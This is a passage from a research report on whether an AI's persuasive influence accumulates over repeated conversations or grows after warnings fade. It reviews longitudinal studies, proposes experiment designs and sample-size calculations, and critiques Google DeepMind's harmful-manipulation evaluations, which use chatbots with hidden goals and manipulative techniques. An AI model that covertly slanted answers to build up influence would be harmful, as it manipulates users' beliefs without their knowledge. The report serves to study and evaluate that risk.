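In the long follow-up of political attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months. If we treat the interval as ten months for everyone and assume a steady rate of decay, about 83% of the effect remains from one month to the next. Monthly conversations would then add up to about 67 points after a year and approach a ceiling of about 74.

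The same two measurements also fit a curve in which the effect falls to 1.9 points within a month and then stays there. Each earlier conversation would contribute 1.9 points, and the total just after the twelfth would be 12.9 + 11 × 1.9, or about 34 points.

| Total influence (points) | Steady decay | Quick fall to a lasting 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One month after a single conversation | 10.7 | 1.9 |
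| Ten months after a single conversation | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Just after the twelfth monthly conversation | 67 | 34 |
| Ten months after the twelfth | 10 | 23 |
| Ceiling for monthly conversations | 74 | None |

Steady decay produces about twice as much influence as the quick fall while the conversations continue, but ten months after they stop, the quick fall leaves more than twice as much. A single follow-up at ten months can't distinguish the two curves. One at a month could, because the effect would be 10.7 points under steady decay and 1.9 under the quick fall. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, which would be about 5 of the 12.9 points. If the effect fell to 5 points after a month and then declined steadily to 1.9, the total after twelve conversations would be about 48 points. The two studies used different AI models and issues,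 so this only illustrates how much one extra measurement could matter.

The model assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which can't be true for long, so these totals are not forecasts. With weekly conversations, for example, steady decay would imply a ceiling of about 300 points on a 100-point scale. People who already agree have less room to move, and others will start to resist or hear opposing views. If each conversation instead closes the same share of the remaining distance to full agreement, the ceiling for monthly conversations under steady decay falls from 74 points to about 37 for someone who would otherwise be at 40. The 1.9-point figure is also uncertain, and its confidence interval gives a twelve-conversation total of between 17 and 49 points after a quick fall.

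Even so, the arithmetic suggests that repetition could make up for a good deal of distrust. Someone's doubts might cut the effect of each conversation to a fifth, or 2.6 points. If that effect decayed steadily, eleven monthly conversations would move her slightly further than one conversation moves a person without those doubts. If it fell quickly at first instead, she would need nearly thirty. Either way, she wouldn't need to forget her doubts, so this could happen without a sleeper effect.

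### Repeated use of a biased AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people can absorb an AI's bias while rejecting most of its corrections. In one experiment, 50 participants briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. After each answer, they saw an AI's judgment and could change their own. Half of the sets were sadder, but the AI had been trained on slightly biased human answers and classified about 65% of all the sets as sad.

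When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer only about a third of the time. But their first answers to each set, given before they saw the AI's judgment of it, drifted toward the AI's. They called 50.7% of the sets sad in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift, though those answers were also less biased. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a human's, the figure reached only 55.3%.

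In a second task, participants estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. Those who worked with a biased algorithm became more biased with each block, and those who worked with an accurate one became more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that an AI's effects can accumulate, but it doesn't show whether they accumulate when people distrust the AI. The participants had no warning about the AI, and they may have kept their answers because they trusted their own eyes. They were still working with the AI when they gave the biased answers, so the drift might have faded soon after they stopped. A habit of seeing faces as sad may also form more easily than a belief about speed limits.

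In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship, while others were cold and formal. At the end of the month, people who had talked to the warm versions believed more strongly that AI systems in general are conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

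Either accumulation or timing could explain this, because the people with one conversation answered a month after it, while the daily users answered soon after their most recent one. A single conversation's effect might have been several points at first and then faded. The researchers could have separated the effect of the number of conversations from that of their recency by adding people whose only conversation came at the end of the month. They also didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

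*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that comes closer to the resident's situation. In it, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with the same AI about one topic, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. They rated their trust in language models before each conversation and reported afterwards how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The paper does not analyse how opinions changed over the four weeks. Such an analysis would have to rely on people's own reports of influence, which are often wrong, and would lack a comparison group that discussed something else.

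### A month of dialogues about misinformation

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 adults from the United States and Britain for a month. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

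With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0, and nearly all of this fall came from fake items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot helped, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

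Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the AI and lost some ability to spot fakes themselves. However, nobody in the study did the same tasks without the AI, so the fall could also be due to harder later items or to less effort by the third session. The researchers acknowledge that tiredness after the conversations could explain part of the fall.

The researchers also counted phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense" in the conversations. By this measure, people's agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% at week 0 to 28.5% at week 4, although the paper elsewhere gives the starting figure as 20.9%. Falling distrust could explain the rise, but other explanations are possible. The chatbot argued for the correct answer, so people had good reason to agree with it. It also expressed agreement with them more often as the month went on, so the conversations may have become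 friendlier on both sides. The researchers gave nobody a reason to doubt the chatbot, so they couldn't observe how such doubt changed.

The participants' written answers are more direct evidence about distrust. The researchers judged that 18 of the 67 began sceptical and grew more confident in the AI. One of these participants complained at week 0 that the AI hadn't cited its sources, then said at week 4 that it had taught them to check several sources. Another eight participants became more sceptical. These categories are loose, though, because the paper uses the same participant's answers to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

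### Does distrust fall with use?

Other studies suggest that distrust can weaken over time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites research in which experts came to trust an AI despite recognising its imperfections. Ordinary users may do the same.

Attitudes may also carry over from one system to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of it converged on their perceptions of their own companions. This finding does not show whether they believed what the chatbot told them.

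A fall in liking is not a reliable sign that people will take less of a chatbot's advice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people came to like a chatbot less, and told it less about themselves, over seven short conversations in three weeks. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet the gap in reliance between people who discussed personal problems and those who discussed politics, who relied on the chatbot less, widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice.

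### Reasons to doubt accumulation

Opposing information could prevent much of the build-up. If the resident talked every month to an AI that argued for the speed limit one month and against it the next, the model with steady decay implies that her view would eventually swing about 7 points either side of where it began. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that existing attitudes and limited attention have long made lasting changes of opinion difficult. Without payment, few people would discuss a policy question for as long as their participants did. But opposing information helps only if it reaches people. The speed limit has campaigners on both sides, while a slight slant in answers to hundreds of unrelated questions may have no organised opponents.

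People may also learn from an AI's errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by having each participant discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that argued either for the right answer every time or for a wrong answer every time. When participants were shown the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

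Reliance in these experiments began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Similarly, *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that trust fell after runs of misleading explanations and rose after runs of correct ones. The resident will soon find out if the chatbot gives her a bad recipe, but she may never learn how many injuries the speed limit prevented. If the chatbot is reliable on questions she can check, she could therefore come to trust it on questions she can't.

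Public scepticism about AI may also grow. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that most people in their control group had no strong opinion about the political bias of language models, but expect this to change as politicians question the systems' neutrality. US President Donald Trump, for instance, has often called AI "woke". Such scepticism would probably protect one party's supporters more than the other's, and it might slow the build-up of effects without stopping it. The longer warning in their experiment removed 28% of the effect. If a warning did the same in every conversation, the ceiling under steady decay would fall from 74 points to about 53.

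## Study designs that could detect delayed and cumulative effects

The AI experiments that tested warnings measured beliefs on the same day, and those that followed people for weeks did not give a random half of them a reason to doubt the AI. One experiment could test warnings and also follow people for weeks. It would randomly vary whether people get the advice, whether and when they get a reason to doubt it, and how long they wait before giving their opinion.

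### Advice, warning and delay

Suppose researchers recruit people from many towns and have each person talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. The chatbot argues for a lower speed limit with a random half of them and discusses something unrelated, such as recipes, with the rest. Within each half, a third of the participants get no warning about the chatbot, a third read one before the conversation and a third read it afterwards. Half of each group then rate their support for the lower limit from 0 to 100 on the same day, and the other half rate it six weeks later. The design therefore has 12 groups (2 × 3 × 2).

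To test whether the timing of a warning matters, researchers could borrow the design of *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021). In two experiments with 2,683 people, Brashier and colleagues showed "true" and "false" tags before, during or after headlines, showed a control group no tags, and measured belief a week later.

The warning has to cancel most of the advice's influence at first, which an "AI-generated" label would probably not do. It should also be true, so researchers could use a chatbot that really does get a third of such questions wrong. They could have it give an argument they know is sound, so that the study doesn't leave participants with a false belief for six weeks. They should choose the warning by measuring in a pilot study how much it reduces the shift in opinion, since trust ratings are a poor guide to that.

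Each comparison group rules out a different explanation for a later rise in support:

| Group | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No advice, no warning | Opinion was changing anyway |
| No advice, warning | The warning itself changed people's views on speed limits |
| Advice, no warning | The advice never persuaded anyone, or the warning never reduced its influence |
| Advice, warning beforehand | The timing of the warning makes no difference |
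| Same-day answers in every group | The influence was already this large on the first day |

An absolute sleeper effect is growth in the influence of the discounted advice, so the test uses four of the 12 groups. If B is the average rating in a group, then

influence(t) = B(advice, warning, t) − B(no advice, warning, t)

contrast = influence(six weeks) − influence(same day)

The contrast has to be positive, and the influence on the first day must not be below zero, because otherwise the rise could be a fading boomerang. In these invented results, the warning comes after the conversation:

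| | Same day | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and warning | 52 | 56 |
| Warning only | 50 | 51 |
| Influence despite the warning | 2 | 5 |
| Advice only | 62 | 57 |
| Neither | 50 | 51 |
| Influence without the warning | 12 | 6 |

The contrast is 5 − 2, or 3 points. The warning reduced the advice's influence by 10 points on the first day but by only 1 point six weeks later, mostly because the advice's influence on the group without a warning halved.

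Researchers should publish all four averages as well as the contrast. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) points out that a difference between two groups can change because the comparison group changed. Suppose people who got the advice and the warning stay at 52, while a campaign against the speed limit pulls the comparison group down from 50 to 45. The gap grows from 2 points to 7, so the contrast is 5 points, although the people who read the advice support the limit no more than before. The advice may have protected them against the campaign, which would be a real effect but not one caused by forgetting the warning.

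Averages can also hide a boomerang effect, in which some readers move away from the advice. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing the groups' full distributions of ratings on the first day. If 15% of people rate the limit below 20 after the advice and the warning, but only 8% do after the warning alone, the advice probably annoyed some of them, and part of any later rise in ratings may be their annoyance wearing off.

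### Why people should answer only once

When a study measures change by asking the same people twice, the first question can alter the second answer. *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) tested a video that prepares people to resist misinformation. Forty-eight hours later, participants who had taken a test straight after the video were still 0.42 standard deviations better than a control group at telling untrustworthy social media posts from neutral ones. Those first tested after 48 hours were no better than the control group (0.01). The researchers found similar results with a game, and evidence that the early test had strengthened people's memory of the lessons.

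That test let people practise a skill, so a single question about a belief may have a smaller effect. But the question could still bias a study of the sleeper effect in either direction. Asking about the speed limit on the first day might make people rehearse the advice or their reasons for doubting it, or they might later repeat their first answer to be consistent. If the question states the chatbot's claim, the repetition could also make the claim seem truer.

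*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) shows how repeated questions can mislead. The study gave people in India, Singapore and the United States help with fact-checking, some of it from a chatbot, and tested them again a week later. The American results hinted that the benefit had lasted, but the researchers traced this to items that people had already seen. In Singapore, by contrast, the chatbot group's performance declined, and the decline was concentrated in the repeated items.

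Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising whether people are asked on the same day or later. Each person gives an opinion on the speed limit only once after the conversation, and the same-day group's answers show what the delayed group would have said on the first day. Researchers can still ask for everyone's opinion a week before the conversation, among questions on twenty other topics, because all the groups get the same extra question.

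*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on fact-checks with 6,983 Americans. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the first used real claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, and measured belief immediately and two weeks later. The second corrected two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and one about Kamala Harris's position on police funding, and made the time lag an experimental treatment. Some randomly chosen participants also received reminders to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate.

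The fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but their effects weakened after about five to seven days and had largely faded within two weeks. With the reminders, the effects lasted up to two weeks. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary of the research from Song's group, suggests that people had not forgotten the corrections but no longer had them in mind. This is close to dissociation, although the reminders would also have helped people who had forgotten.

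A fading correction is only half of a sleeper effect. The false claim must also still have some influence when the correction has faded, and with well-known claims about Trump and Harris, it would be hard to find a comparison group that had never heard them. The result is more useful as a guide to how quickly doubts might fade. If "largely" means that 80% of the effect had gone after two weeks, it halved about every six days. The AI's influence on political attitudes halved roughly every three weeks. In the model with two fading curves, these rates give the following results for advice that would shift opinion by 10 points without a warning:

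| Warning's initial effect | Influence on the same day | Peak | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes half of the influence | 5.0 | 5.7 (day 7) | 2.5 |
| Removes all of it | 0.0 | 4.3 (day 15) | 2.4 |

Fact-checks concern specific claims and most AI warnings are general, so the real rates could be quite different. But the example shows that a single late follow-up can miss an earlier rise in influence. With the weaker warning, researchers who waited six weeks would see only that influence had fallen by half. A better design would randomly assign people to answer on the same day or after one, two or six weeks.

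### What to measure

The follow-up should start with a question that the advice is relevant to but that doesn't mention it, because some of the other questions would remind people of the chatbot. For example, researchers could ask how many ambulance call-outs a town of a certain size should expect in the year after it lowers its speed limit. People who still rely on the chatbot's injury figure should give lower answers. Questions like this also avoid asking whether a claim is accurate, which could work like one of the reminders in the study by Chae and colleagues.

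Researchers could next ask participants to make a choice that involves giving something up, such as whether to donate part of a bonus to a road safety charity. Kirk and colleagues used this kind of choice to check what people said about their attachment to a chatbot. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Those who did had reported more sadness about the conversations ending than those who did not (65.6 compared with 35.9 points out of 100). Such a choice is harder to fake than a rating, but it is a less precise measure because people give to charity for many reasons.

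Researchers should ask people directly about the speed limit and how confident they are only after that. Questions about where people heard the arguments, whether they remember a warning and how much they trust the chatbot should come last, because asking any of them earlier could bring back the doubt that researchers expect to have faded.

Researchers should repeat the warning before the first question for a random half of the delayed groups. If this reminder removes the growth in the advice's influence, people had either forgotten the reason for doubt or stopped thinking of it. Answers about the warning from the other half, who got no reminder, can help distinguish these two explanations. If the reminder makes little difference, people probably give the reason for doubt less weight than they did at first.

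Pratkanis and colleagues thought that having participants rate the source on the first day helped to produce the sleeper effect, so a trust question straight after the warning might itself affect later opinions. Researchers could omit the question for the delayed groups or ask it of a random half of the participants in them. The same-day groups can answer it after giving their opinions, along with questions about why they discounted the advice.

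Following the people who rejected the advice on the first day would not by itself show how the advice affected them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used a related analysis. It examined whether people whose belief in conspiracy theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk fell more after a conversation with an AI also believed less, about a month afterwards, in a later conspiracy theory. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a causal effect, because something else could have influenced both the fall in belief and the later belief, but they thought this unlikely because only a few minutes separated the first two measurements.

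The problem is more serious for rejected advice, because people who score low on one day will tend to score higher the next time, whatever they read. Researchers could avoid this by measuring distrust of AI before the conversation, then comparing distrustful people who got the advice with equally distrustful people who did not.

### How many people it takes

The contrast combines four averages, and the random error in all of them adds up. With n people in each group, its standard error is 2/√n standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect d must be about 2.8 times the standard error, so

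n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

For d = 0.08, this gives about 4,900 people per group, or 19,600 across all four. That effect is 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, and is the average rise Kumkale and Albarracín found among people who had discounted a message. Groups of this size for all 12 combinations would take nearly 59,000 people.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on the strength of the warning. In the example above, the warning that removed half of the AI's influence led to a rise of only 0.7 points at its peak, which would take about 40,000 people per group to detect. The warning that removed all of it led to a rise of 4.3 points, which would take about 1,060 per group. A stronger warning would therefore help far more than a few thousand extra participants, although results from an unusually strong warning would apply less well to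 the mild doubts that most people have.

Researchers can also get more information from each person:

| Design | Total number of people for d = 0.08 |
|---|---|
| Four groups, one answer each | 19,600 |
| The same, adjusted for opinions before the conversation | 10,000 |
| Two groups, the same people answering at both times | 2,900 |
| Twelve topics per person, with one answer on each | 1,500 |

The second and third rows assume a correlation of 0.7 between a person's answers at different times. People's earlier answers then explain about half of the variation in their later ones, so knowing them halves the sample needed. Asking people twice reduces it much further, but the first question can then affect the answer to the second.

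Using many topics avoids that problem. In the last row, each person gets advice on six of twelve topics. They answer questions about three topics with advice and three without on the same day, and about the other six later. The figure is based on the assumptions that one person's answers on different topics have a correlation of 0.1 and that the advice affects different people and topics about equally. The warning would still have to vary between people, because anyone who learns that a chatbot is unreliable will probably distrust it on every topic.

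Henderson and colleagues used this approach to follow the illusory truth effect for a month. They divided 128 statements into eight sets of 16, and each participant rated every statement only once. Simulations indicated that if 440 people completed the study, it would have a 95% chance of detecting a 0.1-point change in the effect on the seven-point scale. Their analysis also allowed for differences between statements. Ignoring these differences can produce false positives, because an effect might depend on the few statements or topics the researchers happened to pick. Researchers can solve this problem by adding more topics, but not by adding more people.

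AI advice is harder to test in this way than trivia, because a person can read 64 statements in 15 minutes but can't have 64 conversations in that time. A study could use short written answers from an AI on a dozen topics, but people would think less about each answer than about a ten-minute conversation on a single topic. That could matter because the sleeper effect seems to require people to take in the arguments before they discount them.

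### People who don't come back

These numbers refer to people who finish the study. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans completed the first session, but only 350 returned two weeks later, a loss of 34%. At that rate, researchers who need 19,600 people at the end have to start with about 29,700.

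The study also reported a pattern like a sleeper effect. Some participants had to argue against their own political views while a chatbot defended them. Their general tendency to take other people's perspectives did not rise significantly during either session, but it rose slightly in the two weeks between them, by 0.17 standard deviations of the individual changes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's eloquent defence of participants' real views may have acted as a discounting cue for the arguments participants had made themselves. Participants might then have forgotten the chatbot's case sooner than their own.

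The idea is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison group, who wrote essays against their own views without AI, had only 10 people left for this analysis. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance or correct for multiple comparisons, and they present the result as a hypothesis to test. They also measured a general trait rather than belief in a particular message.

Losing a third of the participants is worse when the losses are uneven. Women and Republicans were more likely to drop out of this study. Researchers can give more weight to the women and Republicans who returned so that the final sample resembles the original, but this works only for characteristics they have measured. If people who resented the advice were also less likely to return, reweighting by party and gender would not correct for their absence.

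Finding no significant pattern among dropouts may offer little reassurance. Teng and colleagues found no association between gender and dropping out of their study of moral judgments (p = 0.69). Only six people had left, 2 of the 23 men and 4 of the 30 women. With so few dropouts, the test could have missed a large difference, and it did not address whether the people who left had responded differently to the chatbot.

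Bounding shows how much dropout could change the result. Suppose 66% of each group return, and among those who return, 60% of the people who got the advice support the speed limit, compared with 50% of those who did not. The difference is 10 percentage points. If everyone missing from the advice group opposed the limit and everyone missing from the other group supported it, the true difference would be −27 points. With the opposite assumption, it would be +41 points.

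Such extremes are implausible, so researchers often use a narrower method. If 70% of the advice group return but only 66% of the other group do, they remove the surplus, about 6% of those who returned from the advice group. They run the analysis once without the people who gave the highest ratings and once without those who gave the lowest. Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would have returned with or without the advice should lie between the two results, provided the advice made no one less likely to return. In the long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders held up under both reweighting and bounding.

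Randomising the delay also creates a problem, because everyone in the same-day groups answers but only some people in the delayed groups return six weeks later, so the two sets of answers come from different kinds of people. Researchers can solve this by inviting everyone to both sessions and asking about other topics in the extra session, which is at six weeks for the same-day groups and on the first day for the delayed groups. They can then compare the groups using only the people who returned.

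The best way to deal with dropout is to prevent it. Henderson and colleagues told participants about all four sessions at the start, paid them for the first two sessions only after the second, and added a bonus for finishing. At each later session, only about 2% to 4% of the people they invited back failed to turn up, although they had recruited people with a record of completing studies, who may be unusually conscientious.

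### Other sources and other chatbots

Participants keep reading and using AI after the first session. If a fifth of the people who got no advice later ask their own chatbot about speed limits and get the same argument, the measured influence shrinks by about a fifth. It can also grow if people who got the advice later ask other AI tools for more, as patients in *Directional AI Advice* may have done.

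Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing obscure subjects, such as the best way to resurface a footpath, which people rarely hear about in the news. This makes the results easier to interpret but the study less realistic. Researchers can also ask people at the end whether they looked up the subject or discussed it with an AI. But they should not exclude those who did, because the advice may have prompted the search, and removing more people from one group than the other would undo the randomisation.

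The same principle applies when people don't do as the researchers asked. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 17.3% of the participants asked to argue against their own views did not do so. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because those who complied were probably more open-minded to begin with. A related problem arose in *Directional AI Advice*, where some patients came back during the experiment and ended up in a different group. The researchers classified each patient by their group at the first visit. Both choices tend to make effects look smaller, but they keep the comparison fair.

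### Testing for accumulation

An experiment on accumulation has to separate the number of exposures from how recent they are. Suppose everyone talks to an assistant about local issues once a week for 12 weeks. In some weeks it slants its answers in favour of regulation, and in the others it is neutral. Researchers assign people at random to one of six schedules:

| Group | Weeks with slanted answers |
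|---|---|
| Never | None |
| Once, early | 1 |
| Once, late | 12 |
| Four times, spread out | 3, 6, 9 and 12 |
| Four times, close together | 9 to 12 |
| Always | 1 to 12 |

People in every group spend the same time with the assistant, so merely chatting with an AI can't explain differences between them. Comparing "always" with "once, late" shows what the earlier exposures add, because both groups had their last slanted conversation in the same week. Comparing the two groups with a single exposure shows how fast one exposure fades. The two groups with four exposures differ only in spacing. Kirk and colleagues could not make these comparisons with their two separate studies. Hwang and colleagues could compare even less, because everyone in their four-week study talked to the same chatbot.

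A random half of each group would also read at the start that the assistant may be slanted, to test the effects of advice that people discount. Effects could then accumulate despite the warning, or the warning could wear off, so that later conversations have more influence. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving everyone the same new advice on an unrelated subject in the last week. If the warning has worn off, the people who read it should give this advice about as much weight as everyone else does.

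Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a more thorough design, which they call a stepped double wedge. Some people always use an algorithm and some never do. Others start at randomly chosen times, and others stop at randomly chosen times. In the speed limit example, the average support in week 8 might be:

| Slanted answers | Support in week 8 |
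|---|---|
| Never | 50 |
| For the first time in week 8 | 55 |
| Every week so far | 62 |
| Every week until week 7, then neutral | 58 |

The immediate effect of a slanted conversation is then 5 points. Repeated exposure adds another 7, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect, for a total of 12. The last group is still 8 points above the people who never got slanted answers, which means that much of the effect lasted at least a week after the exposure ended.

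If effects accumulate, a person's views after a neutral conversation still reflect the slanted ones before it. Randomising each conversation separately and comparing views after slanted and neutral ones would be simpler, but the comparison would therefore be biased. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated exposure. They developed their design for algorithms that recommend a single decision and don't change during the trial, which excludes most chatbots, though they expect the same ideas to apply. A 12-week trial using their design would need 24 different schedules, so the six groups above may be a better place to start.

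Long trials depend on participants doing their assigned tasks, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* is a good example of how to monitor this. It randomly assigned 183 people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Participants earned a weekly bonus of $5 for taking part on five days, $7 for six and $10 for all seven. They took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and a researcher checked them within 12 hours of submission. On average, participants took part on 6.6 days a week, with almost no difference between the groups, and 85% finished the study. Four weeks later, 86% of those who finished answered a survey about whether they were still using the chatbot or playing the games.

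A study of accumulation would need to ask that last question, because people who keep using the assistant after the trial are still exposed to it. Word games would be a poor comparison for a slanted assistant because they involve no advice. Screenshots prove that people opened an app but not that they read the answers, so researchers who run their own assistant should record the conversations.

As planned, the trial analysed only the people who finished. This is risky in a study of persuasion because people who dislike the slant may leave, making the remaining users seem to have grown more favourable to it. Paying people to stay reduces this problem but makes the trial less like ordinary life, where users can switch to another chatbot.

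The final difficulty is that frequent surveys would bring back the problem of repeated questioning, because asking about regulation every week for 12 weeks might teach people what the study is about. It would be safer to question most participants only before the trial and at the end, and a small random group every week to see whether the extra questions change their final answers.

### Reading a null result

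If the contrast is not statistically significant, influence may have stayed level, or the study may have been too small to detect a change. An equivalence test helps to tell these apart. Researchers decide in advance what size of change would be too small to matter, say 2 points in either direction, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the contrast. If the whole interval lies between −2 and 2, they can conclude that any change was too small to matter.

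| 90% confidence interval for the contrast | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.0 to 1.5 | No meaningful change |
| 0.3 to 1.8 | Influence grew, but by too little to matter |
| −3 to 5 | The study can't tell |
| 2.5 to 6 | Influence grew by a meaningful amount |

Showing that an effect is absent can take more people than detecting it. With a margin of 2 points and a standard deviation of 25, a study needs about 5,350 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, even if the true change is zero. Researchers who only want to rule out growth in influence, not decay, can test the upper limit alone with about 3,900 per group.

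Henderson and colleagues calculated before collecting any data that their study had a 95% chance of detecting a change of 0.14 in the illusory truth effect, on the statistical scale they used. If there was no change, the study had only a 37% chance of ruling out one of that size, but a 93% chance of ruling out one of 0.20. They didn't need to test for the absence of a change, because the effect clearly shrank.

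*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* found an effect that was the same size after two weeks as on the first day (p = 0.99 for a difference), but it could not rule out a substantial change. The 90% confidence interval for the change, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from a loss of about 41% of the original effect to a gain of about 41%. To have a good chance of showing that the effect stayed within 25% of its original size, the study would have needed about 3,400 people instead of 400.

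Even a precise null result counts against the sleeper effect only if the warning removed much of the advice's influence on the first day and the advice still influenced unwarned people at the follow-up. If the warning initially reduced the advice's influence by only 1 point, forgetting the warning could not increase that influence by 2 points.

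## What evaluations of AI systems measure and what they would need to add

AI developers and public bodies already run large experiments on persuasion. Most measure beliefs before and right after a conversation, but do not include a randomised warning or a later survey.

### Google DeepMind's tests

In September 2025, Google's AI research company, Google DeepMind, added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in severe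 harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable.

The definition would cover influence that builds up over many conversations, but the tests involve only one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Researchers recorded people's opinions before and afterwards, and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not detectably more than its predecessor, and the company concluded that the model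 was below the threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro's successor also stayed below the level that triggers closer examination. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. For example, if 20% of the people who read cards changed their minds, that ratio would mean that about 47% of those who talked to the chatbot did.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that used the same approach with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, and gave their opinion again. They then decided whether to give up part of a bonus, for instance to try the supplement. At the end of the session,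 the researchers told participants the truth about the experiment. No group received a warning about the chatbot, so the experiments could not test whether doubt created by a warning fades.

To test delayed influence, these experiments would need both a later survey and a control group that reads nothing about the policy. The current control group reads one-sided cards, so the results show how much more persuasive the chatbot is than the cards, rather than its influence as defined here. That comparison could mislead over time. Suppose 30% of people who have read nothing support a policy, compared with 40% of those who read the cards and 60% of those who talked to the chatbot. Six weeks later, the figures are 30%, 30% and 50%. The odds ratio between the chatbot and the cards has risen from 2.25 to 2.33, although the chatbot's influence has fallen from 30 percentage points to 20.

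Akbulut and colleagues also count people who start out opposed as having changed only if they cross the midpoint of the 0-to-100 scale. A move from 49 to 51 counts, but a move from 10 to 45 does not. Wu and colleagues criticise this kind of all-or-nothing measure. Researchers could easily fix the problem by comparing average ratings.

Other teams could make these changes themselves, since King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google DeepMind was releasing the materials needed to repeat the experiments. King cautioned that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in real life. The company's next steps include work on deeply held personal beliefs, audio, video and AI agents, but King does not mention following participants for longer.

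### Other developers and public bodies

OpenAI tested whether an AI's influence lasted in a study of more than 3,800 Americans, described in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o. Participants listened to an AI-generated voice clip or talked to the model, and a week later the effects on their opinions were close to zero. In April 2025, however, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage policies and its guidelines for model behaviour.

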